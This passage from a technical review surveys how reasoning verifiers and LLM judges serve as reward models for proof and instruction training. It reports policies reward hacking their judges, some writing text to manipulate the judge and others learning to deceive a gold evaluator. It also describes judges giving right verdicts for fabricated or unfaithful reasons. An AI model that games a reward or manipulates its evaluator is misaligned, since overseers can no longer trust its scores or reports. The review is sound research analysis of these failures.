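| Verifier | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 difficult cases |
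|---|---|---|
| Plain | over 98% | 82.7% |
| Reasoning | over 99% | 99.3% |

On the difficult cases, the plain verifier made about 79 mistakes and the reasoning verifier made three. But the researchers had picked these cases because the plain verifier couldn't grade them reliably. On the training examples, the gap was less than two points.

One difficulty for the plain verifier was recognizing that 2¹⁹ and 524288 are equal. It sometimes output "YES" for such pairs and sometimes "NO". It had to decide in a single step, while a reasoning verifier can do the multiplication first.

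The paper also says that policies can exploit loopholes in a plain verifier, and that detailed reasoning makes this harder. For example, a plain verifier might accept an empty answer. The claim is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training policies against each verifier.

For creative writing and other tasks without a reference answer, ByteDance used a generative reward model instead of the reasoning verifier. The model compared two responses, and the probability of its "YES" or "NO" became the reward. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that this made training more stable than using a conventional reward model, possibly because it produced fewer extreme scores.

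The developer StepFun measured how a better verifier affects the policy trained with it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that an internal model trained for 450 steps with language-model verifiers for science and math did 2.0% better on average than one trained with a rule-based program. This shows that a more flexible verifier can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from reasoning.

### Training a proof verifier on expert scores

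A policy can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many problems require a proof rather than a final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade entire proofs without a reference solution. They note that models trained only on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a math competition website. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

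The verifier writes an analysis that lists any faults, then gives its own score on the same scale. The researchers trained it by GRPO with the reward

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

where the format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 if not. When the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, half that for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

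This reward encourages caution because a score of 0.5 always earns at least half the reward. Giving full marks has a higher expected reward only when the experts probably gave full marks too.

A verifier can match the experts' score on a flawed proof without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by x in its fourth step without showing that x is not zero, and the experts gave it 0. A verifier that misses this error but objects to a valid second step can also give the proof 0 and earn the full reward. The reward usually discourages inventing faults in correct proofs, because the verifier's score will then differ from the experts', but it doesn't discourage inventing them in flawed proofs. Invented faults do harm later, when a prover (a policy that writes proofs) tries to fix them.

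### Checking the faults that a verifier names

Shao and colleagues dealt with invented faults by training a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier, to check the first one's analysis. Experts rated a set of analyses, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the meta-verifier to match the experts' ratings. An analysis gets 1 if all the faults it names are real, its descriptions are accurate, and the score it assigns follows from the faults. It gets 0 if every fault it names is wrong, and 0.5 otherwise.

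The team then continued training the first verifier with this rating as an extra factor:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|) × rating of the analysis

In the example, an analysis that marks only the valid second step as wrong now earns 0, even though its score is correct. One that marks both the division and the second step as wrong earns 0.5. The verifier was also trained to rate analyses, so the final model could both write and rate them.

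With the second check, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The higher ratings suggest that its criticisms became more trustworthy. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain could reflect analyses that merely look better to it. Ratings from experts would have been stronger evidence.

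The meta-verifier also doesn't look for faults that the first verifier missed. It is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only the comparison with the experts' score penalizes such an analysis. A verifier can also earn the full reward by naming one real fault and omitting the rest, if that fault justifies the right score.

### From verifier to prover

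The researchers used the verifier's score as the reward for training a prover. They found that when the prover had to write a proof and grade it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment term is 1 minus the gap between the prover's own score and the verifier's, multiplied by a rating of the faults the prover names. If all those faults are real, the formula gives these rewards:

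| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover earns more for reporting that a proof has failed than for scoring it as correct, and more still for fixing it. These incentives are only as reliable as the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and scores the proof at 1, a prover that also misses the error earns 1.00, while one that reports it and scores itself at 0 earns 0.76.

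In each round, the team improved the verifier, then trained the prover starting from the verifier's weights. As the prover improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labeled examples.

Experts could not label enough of these proofs quickly, so the team automated the labeling by having the verifier analyze each proof many times. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, at least one of sixteen will find it 97% of the time. False alarms also accumulate. If each analysis has a 4% chance of reporting a nonexistent error in a correct proof, 48% of correct proofs will get at least one false alarm in sixteen analyses.

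The second check removes many of these false alarms. Every analysis that reports a fault gets several meta-verifications, and a vote among them decides whether it is upheld. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is upheld, it gets 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give a figure.

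### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the final model searched for a proof by verifying and revising its own attempts. It wrote 64 candidate proofs for each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts graded the results.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
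|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human competitor scored 90.

Experts graded these proofs, so reward hacking can't explain the prover's success. However, the paper doesn't report results for a prover trained without the second check or with a simpler verifier. The results also depend on the extensive search, so they don't show how much the reward model contributed.

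The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems without revising its proofs. This result is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the prover had been trained to score well with it.

### Does rewarding the reasons improve the verdicts?

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the comparison missing from DeepSeek's paper. In *AdvancedMathBench*, they used GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter verifier on university-level proofs, using two different rewards. One depended only on whether the verdict was right. The other also depended on the verifier's reasons, which gpt-oss-120b compared with an expert's written analysis. This check can detect missed faults as well as invented ones. The results below are percentages for 94 held-out proofs, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

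| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

Outcome-only training made the verifier much better at rejecting invalid proofs but worse at accepting valid ones. Rewarding its reasons raised the rejection rate by another 4.8 points, but that is fewer than five proofs in this small test set, so the benefit is uncertain.

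Changes to the training data had a larger effect. The researchers added more expert-labeled proofs, most of them invalid, and the share of valid proofs the verifier accepted fell to 56.8%. They then had models repair about 1,200 faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions and added the results as valid examples, which raised the share to 81.4%. Finally, they accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate judgments. The balanced score reached 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

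General-purpose models often reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. Of the invalid proofs in the full set of 888, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3%, but only 55.1% with a sound explanation. Other models accepted too many invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Both models have since been superseded.

Being good at writing proofs only partly helped models grade them. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models on 31 problems and found that better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but proving ability correlated only weakly with the balanced score (0.21). One reason is that GPT-5.5, the best prover, also rejected many valid proofs over minor omissions.

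### Strict verifiers and shared blind spots

NVIDIA used a similar approach for the 2026 IMO, where its system scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a prover with most of DeepSeek's reward design but left out the reward for self-assessment. The judges ran on 16 of the training run's 272 nodes, compared with half the nodes for the reward model in the Meta and Yale study.

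During the competition, the system searched for proofs and accepted one only if all 16 judgments from two models gave it full marks. The researchers later tested this rule and several alternatives on 300 proofs, most of them difficult to judge. A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct.

| Verifier | Judgments that must approve | Incorrect proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) |
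|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Model trained on written examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both trained models | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both trained models | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

The first trained model became a much stricter verifier, although its reinforcement learning covered only proof writing. The second was stricter still without any reinforcement learning. It was trained on about 415,000 written examples, including 236,000 verifications. Both rejected far more correct proofs than the original model did, so this test doesn't show that either was better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones.

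Extreme strictness suits a search. If the verifier rejects a correct proof, the search continues and can return to that proof later, whereas accepting an incorrect proof ends the search with the wrong result. The same rule would make a poor training reward because it would deny credit to four out of five correct proofs in a set like this one.

One accepted proof in the development tests relied on a false claim about symmetry. All 24 judgments from NVIDIA's three models had given it full marks, but the jury gave it 0 out of 7.

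Something similar happened at the IMO, where the official graders gave the system only one point each on Problems 3 and 6, although NVIDIA's verifiers and the outside jury had both given those proofs more credit. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a blind spot that the models share. As with ensembles of classifiers, adding votes doesn't correct a mistake that every model makes.

### Beyond mathematics

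Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, and a second verifier can check whether a reported error is real. Neither can settle whether a story is dull, so high accuracy in math is weak evidence that a reasoning judge will provide a good reward for creative writing or advice.

Developers have nevertheless begun using reasoning judges for such tasks. StepFun trained one to compare each response with a fixed reference response. A second verifier, MetaRM, reduced the judge's training reward when the judge reached the right preference through faulty logic. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark in a 200-step training experiment. The experiment compared the judge only with the same kind of judge without MetaRM, so it doesn't show whether either would beat a classifier.

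DeepSeek stopped using classifier-style reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. The company says that this makes scoring highly robust and requires few human labels, but it gives no figures comparing the method with a classifier. Using one model for both roles is also risky, because the model may overlook the same mistakes in judging that it makes in writing.

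## When reinforcement learning rewards right verdicts reached for wrong reasons

DeepSeek added a second verifier to its math system because a judge can give a flawed proof the right score while naming the wrong flaw. Judges of ordinary responses can make the same mistake, and outcome-only reinforcement learning doesn't discourage it. In February 2026, the Qwen team at Alibaba and a team from StepFun and Tsinghua University each measured the effect of this training by changing only the judge's reward. In most of their comparisons, rewarding the verdict alone made the judges' reasons worse. Adding a reward for the reasons improved them and led to better policies, but it also gave the judges more information to learn from.

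### Two possible verdicts

A pairwise judge chooses between only two verdicts, so it can reach the right one through invalid reasoning more easily than a model solving a math problem, which has many possible answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models almost never combined a right answer with wrong reasoning on a standard set of math problems. They also compared judges' critiques of response pairs with those of human annotators, and found that many right verdicts came with flawed critiques. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

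*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge picks the sympathetic response and gives as its reason that the list is easy to scan. The verdict matches the label, so outcome-only training rewards the judgment in full. If the list did decide the verdict, the same judge may later reward a policy for adding bullets to cold answers.

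### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen study, measured how often judges share people's reasons. It used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compare two responses and explain their choice. GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 comparisons into separate points, about four per comparison, and dropped vague remarks such as "better overall".

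The judge being tested lists five reasons before its verdict. Another language model then matches them with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark can't count several times. The judge's rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human points, averaged over all comparisons.

In one comparison, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. The experts preferred the second of two responses. They noted that the first omitted the app's name, used hashtags and exceeded the length limit, and that the second left out the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 identified three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini identified none and instead praised the second response for its emoji and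 for a heading that gave its length as fewer than 100 characters.

Across all the comparisons, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 40%. Using a different model to do the matching made little difference. The judges also ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons explained by a different group of annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

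### Reasons after outcome-only training

The Qwen researchers then trained two versions of a judge on HelpSteer3 with GRPO. They rewarded one for the verdict alone and the other for the verdict and the reasons together. The table gives percentages, and its last row shows the share of listed reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the verdict only | Reward for the verdict and the reasons |
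|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| One-sided praise | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

During training, the two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that a judge can learn to pick the preferred response without careful checking, so outcome-only training does little to preserve that checking. They take the increase in one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then looks for something to praise.

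Consistency may have dropped partly because the judge words its reasons differently after training. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults when it split up the experts' explanations, so praise for the better response has little to match. In one example, a user asked for the moves of a character in the video game *Streets of Rage*. The experts noted that the worse response called the game "streets of anger", had inconsistent formatting and lacked a section on unique abilities. The untrained judge found the missing section. After outcome-only training, the judge wrote that the better response included all the required sections, which earned no credit. It had also stopped naming specific faults that mattered to the experts, so the decline is probably real, but its size is less certain.

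The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually has a much narrower meaning. It describes a model that behaves well during training to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue different goals later. The judges in the Qwen experiment learned an easy way to earn their reward and showed no sign of hidden goals.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026). They trained a judge that writes several criteria and decides which response is better on each one. Outcome-only reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the judge's final verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its agreement with human evaluations fell from 30.2% to 27.4%, and its accuracy on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

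To fix this, the researchers added a separate model that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the main judge's final verdict. The main judge earns an extra reward when its decision on a criterion agrees with this model's, so it risks losing that reward if it favors the same response on every criterion. They also used high-quality reference criteria to guide the judge during training. With both changes, accuracy rose to 65.8% on single criteria and 76.7% on final verdicts.

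### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

The combined reward in the Qwen study is

reward = verdict × match with human reasons

The first term is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is higher when the judge finds more of the experts' points and lists them earlier. Suppose the experts gave four points and the judge lists five reasons, of which the first and third match. At each match, the formula calculates the fraction of reasons up to that point that match, which is 1/1 and then 2/3. The sum of these fractions divided by the experts' four points is 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, the result would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16.

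A judge can't earn this reward through good reasons alone. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to list good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them.

The formula does not penalize reasons listed after the last match, so a judge can gain by adding more reasons in case another one matches. The Qwen team limited the list to five reasons in tests but not in training. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar multiplied reward but prevents such padding by counting only the first few claims, up to the number in the reference.

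They also point out that multiplying lets GRPO learn from pairs on which every verdict is right, because judgments with better reasons still get higher rewards. Some of the gain from rewarding reasons may therefore come from learning more from the same pairs.

The combined reward made the Qwen judges' verdicts more accurate on both benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
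|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

These are large gains for a change of reward, but only one version learned from the experts' explanations, which contain far more information than a preference label. An outcome-only judge trained on more labels might close some of the gap. The improvement in the reasons also carried over poorly to new material. On creative writing, consistency ended only 1.4 points above its starting level, although it was much higher than after outcome-only training.

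The paper describes its best judge as state of the art, but the classifiers in its comparison are all older. The Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier, released in 2025, scored almost six points higher than that judge on RM-Bench and two points lower on JudgeBench.

The team then trained a policy with each of the two 30-billion-parameter judges and tested both policies on Arena-Hard 2, which covers difficult requests and creative writing.

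| Policy | Difficult requests (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained with the judge rewarded for reasons too | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The seven-point gap in creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals, but the intervals for difficult requests overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge fails to check. The judge with the worse reasons still improved on the starting policy by about 21 points in creative writing, compared with 28 for the other judge. The policies trained for only 90 steps, which may be too few for serious reward hacking to appear.

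### Equal accuracy, different policies

The StepFun and Tsinghua study includes a case in which a policy did collapse. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, the larger judge from Guo and colleagues' study, with Qwen3-14B, an off-the-shelf model. The two agreed with the labels about equally often on three benchmarks. (RewardBench 2 scores are higher here than in its usual form because the researchers split each case into pairs.)

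The judges differed in spurious correctness, which is the share of a judge's right verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. Reasons match only if they name the decisive factors in the reference. Vague reasons don't match, and neither do reasons that name a different fault.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B, accuracy (%) | Qwen3-14B, accuracy (%) | RRM-32B, spurious (%) | Qwen3-14B, spurious (%) |
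|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The researchers used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with PPO. A response earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a reference response written by another model, and −1 otherwise. Both policies earned steadily more reward. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of math, science, code, instruction following and chat, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Responses much longer than the reference automatically earned −1, so the RRM-32B policy can't have earned its rewards just by writing much longer responses.

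This is clear evidence that benchmark accuracy can fail to predict how useful a judge is in training. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size, base model and training as well as in the quality of their reasons. Outcome-only reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce reasons as poor as RRM-32B's. On HelpSteer3, the version of RM-R1 built on an ordinary Qwen model had a spurious rate of 32.9%, lower than Qwen3-14B's, while the rate was 50.7% for the version built on a model trained on R1's reasoning. RRM-32B also started from such a model, which may explain part of its high rate.

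Most models that can judge with or without reasoning had a lower spurious rate when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3, the rate fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Policies trained with R-Align judges

For a cleaner comparison, Lai and colleagues trained two judges from each of two Qwen3 models, using the same data and settings. The outcome-only judge received a reward for every right verdict, while the R-Align judge received one only if gpt-oss-120b also rated its reasons as matching a reference explanation. They then trained a policy with each judge, and another with each original Qwen3 model as the judge.

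In the table, the fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which a judge gives the right verdict for matching reasons. For example, the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge is right on 74.1% of pairs, and 60% of its correct verdicts have matching reasons, so its fidelity score is 44.5%. The last column is the policy's average score on eight tests, which was 53.9 before training.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Policy average |
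|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training clearly made the larger judge's reasons worse, raising its spurious rate by seven to nine points on all three benchmarks. The smaller judge's rate hardly changed, falling by 1.2 points on HelpSteer3 and rising by 1.3 and 2.2 points on the other two. The policy's average also changed little, falling by 0.5 with the smaller judge and rising by 0.3 with the larger. Reinforcement learning on verdicts may therefore add little to a judge that can already reason, at least when the judge is used to train a policy like this one.

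R-Align raised the policy's average score by 1.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge and by 2.6 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, compared with using the same size of untrained judge. With the smaller judges, the R-Align policy scored lower on five of the eight tests, including IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions (26.9 against 35.0). Large gains on two chat tests, WildBench and Arena-Hard 2, outweighed these losses. With the larger judges, the R-Align policy scored higher on six of the eight tests.

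The R-Align judges also had an advantage in their training data. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, so the reward passed on some of a stronger model's knowledge. The study doesn't test supervised training on those explanations, which would have shown whether the benefit came from rewarding good reasons or just from access to them.

### Predicting policy quality from seven judges

Lai and colleagues argue that the quality of a judge's reasons predicts the quality of the policies it trains, while accuracy barely does. On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the policy's average score was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the fidelity score. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

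This calculation uses only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large effect. Its accuracy is ordinary, but its fidelity score is very low and its policy collapsed. Without it, the paper's figures for HelpSteer3 give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy rises to about 0.65, compared with 0.81 and 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score therefore remains the better predictor, but much of the apparent failure of accuracy comes from a single judge.

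The seven judges are also closely related. Six come from the same two Qwen3 models, and two of those six learned from a reward very similar to the fidelity score. The correlation may not hold for judges from other developers, or for classifiers, which don't give reasons that can be checked.

### Who decides what counts as a good reason

The Qwen study compares a judge's reasons with points that people made. In the R-Align study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and then graded the other models' reasons against them. For HelpSteer3, Gemini wrote the explanations by combining comments from human annotators. The other two benchmarks had only labels, so the researchers told Gemini which response was better and asked it to explain why. If the responses had no important difference, they told it to justify the label with minor factors such as tone or formatting. Some of the reference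 explanations may therefore be rationalizations.

Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious rates of any judge tested. On PPE's human votes, it chose the preferred response 62.7% of the time, against 69.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1.6% of its right verdicts counted as spurious, compared with 14.5% of Claude's. A model is likely to agree with explanations it wrote, so its low spurious rates probably overstate the quality of Gemini's reasons.

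The researchers had people repeat the grading on 53 HelpSteer3 judgments. Gemini's grades closely matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. This is evidence that Gemini can compare two explanations, but it doesn't test whether the reference explanations are right. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can have a good reason that the reference lacks. They consider this a small problem in practice because the strongest models rarely disagree with the references.

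However, it is difficult to judge critiques without human references. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* asked models whether each critique in a small set of 49 was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%.

Human critiques are expensive to collect. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs, so they trained a separate model on those to write checklists for the rest. Their judges did better than judges trained with the Qwen reward, which could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The comparison therefore doesn't show which reward is better on equal data.

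An outside test was less favorable to R-Align on accuracy. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the released 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, counting a JudgeBench verdict as right only if it was right in both orders. It averaged 60.7, compared with 60.9 for their own 8-billion-parameter judge, trained on verdicts alone. This suggests that training a judge to match reference reasons doesn't automatically make it more accurate on new benchmarks. The test doesn't repeat the original comparison, though, because their judge was trained with supervised learning and DPO, on different and much less data.

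### Do the written reasons cause the verdict?

A judge's reasons are faithful if they describe what actually led to its verdict. Reasons can match the ones people give and still be unfaithful. A judge might choose the longer response because of its length, then cite a real factual error in the shorter one as its reason. This judge would pass both teams' tests, but a policy trained on its verdicts could still earn reward by writing longer responses.

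A second model that reads only the judge's text can't detect this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* makes the general point that such a grader can't see the computation behind an answer, so it can't tell real reasoning from a fluent explanation written to fit. Rewarding explanations that look good may even encourage judges to write explanations that merely fit the answer. The Qwen judge that listed good reasons and then contradicted them shows how loosely a judge's explanation can be connected to its verdict.

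*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which studies reasoning models in general, reports that reinforcement learning on outcomes can raise accuracy without making the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. Supervised training on a small set of expert reasoning helped, as did adding direct rewards for that dependence.

Researchers can look for unfaithful reasons by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to judge two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program. They kept the summaries the same but showed the judges true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted with the labels. The judges became much more consistent when they had to write down evidence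 from the text before scoring the summaries using only those notes. The study covers only summaries and doesn't test judges before and after reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge's reasons change when the evidence does. In each of 1,000 pairs of responses, they edited one response to change an important fact about it. They had trained their judges to prefer reasons that cite valid evidence, cover the main issues and support the verdict. This training raised the share of judgments that reflected the edit from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen judge and from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama judge. The share that still contained a claim the edit had made false fell from 30.5% to 7.3% for the Qwen judge and from 34.0% to 11.1% for the Llama judge. The reasons became more responsive to the evidence, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't establish that the reasons reflect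 how the judge reaches its verdict.

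## Reasoning judges in general instruction training: the Meta and Yale experiment

The Qwen team trained its policies for only 90 steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained theirs for up to 1,200 steps on general instructions, such as requests for advice, essays and code. Policies trained with answer-only judges eventually got lower scores from the gold evaluator, while those trained with the best reasoning judges got much higher ones. But the researchers read the high-scoring outputs and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold evaluator.

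### The gold evaluator, the judges and the policies

The design follows Gao and colleagues. The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at its highest effort setting before giving each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. It scored responses from Tülu 3, a public collection of preference data, and the smaller judges learned to predict those scores.

All the judges started as Qwen3 models. The answer-only judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. The researchers then used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B as policies against these judges. During each run, they used both the training judge and the gold evaluator to score the policy's responses to a separate set of test prompts.

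In preliminary runs, some policies had written text designed to manipulate the judge, so Liu and colleagues had already added markers around each response and instructed the judges to treat any such attempt as a very poor response.

Answer-only judges learned the gold scores through supervised training. The reasoning judges had two stages of training. They first learned from about 164,000 examples of the gold evaluator's reasoning and scores, and then trained with GRPO. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, which don't affect GRPO's advantages, the reward for a valid score was

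reward = −(judge's score − gold score)²

If the gold score is 7, a judge that answers 6 has a squared error of 1, while answering 4 gives 9. Squared error therefore penalizes large misses much more than small ones. It also favors a middle score when the judge is uncertain about the gold score. If the gold score is equally likely to be 2 or 8, answering 5 always gives a squared error of 9, while answering 8 gives either 0 or 36, which averages 18.

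For judges already trained by distillation, this second stage mainly fixed formatting, so that their judgments ended in a usable score. They had learned how to score mostly from the gold evaluator's written reasoning.

### A finer reward than whole numbers

A judge that gives only whole numbers will often score several responses the same. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often this happens, because tied rewards leave GRPO with little to learn from. Liu and colleagues avoided most ties by using the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge assigns one response a 90% probability of a 9 and a 10% probability of an 8, and assigns another 97% and 3%. The most likely score is 9 for both, but the expected scores are 8.90 and 8.97, so training can still favor the second response.

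Expected scores also tend to be more accurate than the single most likely verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two in 120 tests, and the expected score was more accurate in 92. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time without reasoning, using the expected score raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

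The gain was smaller when GPT-4o wrote an explanation before its score, from 85.1% to 87.4%. As in the RRC experiments, reasoning made the judge's probabilities more extreme, and the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Averaging therefore probably added more information to the answer-only judges' scores in the Meta and Yale study than to the reasoning judges' scores.

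### Answer-only judges delay the problem at best

With enough training, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the answer-only judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose and then fell, and by the end all of these policies showed severe reward hacking. With a larger judge, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a somewhat larger benefit from size. The experiment used school math problems, so an answer key could show whether the policy had improved. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the key. They were asked whether the answer was correct, and the policy's reward came from the probability that they would answer "Yes" rather than "No". The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps. The last column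 covers wrong answers that the policy wrote in the last 50 steps.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Policy's accuracy (%) | Answers the judge accepts (%) | Wrong answers the judge accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 99 |
| 3B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 86 |
| 7B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 47 |

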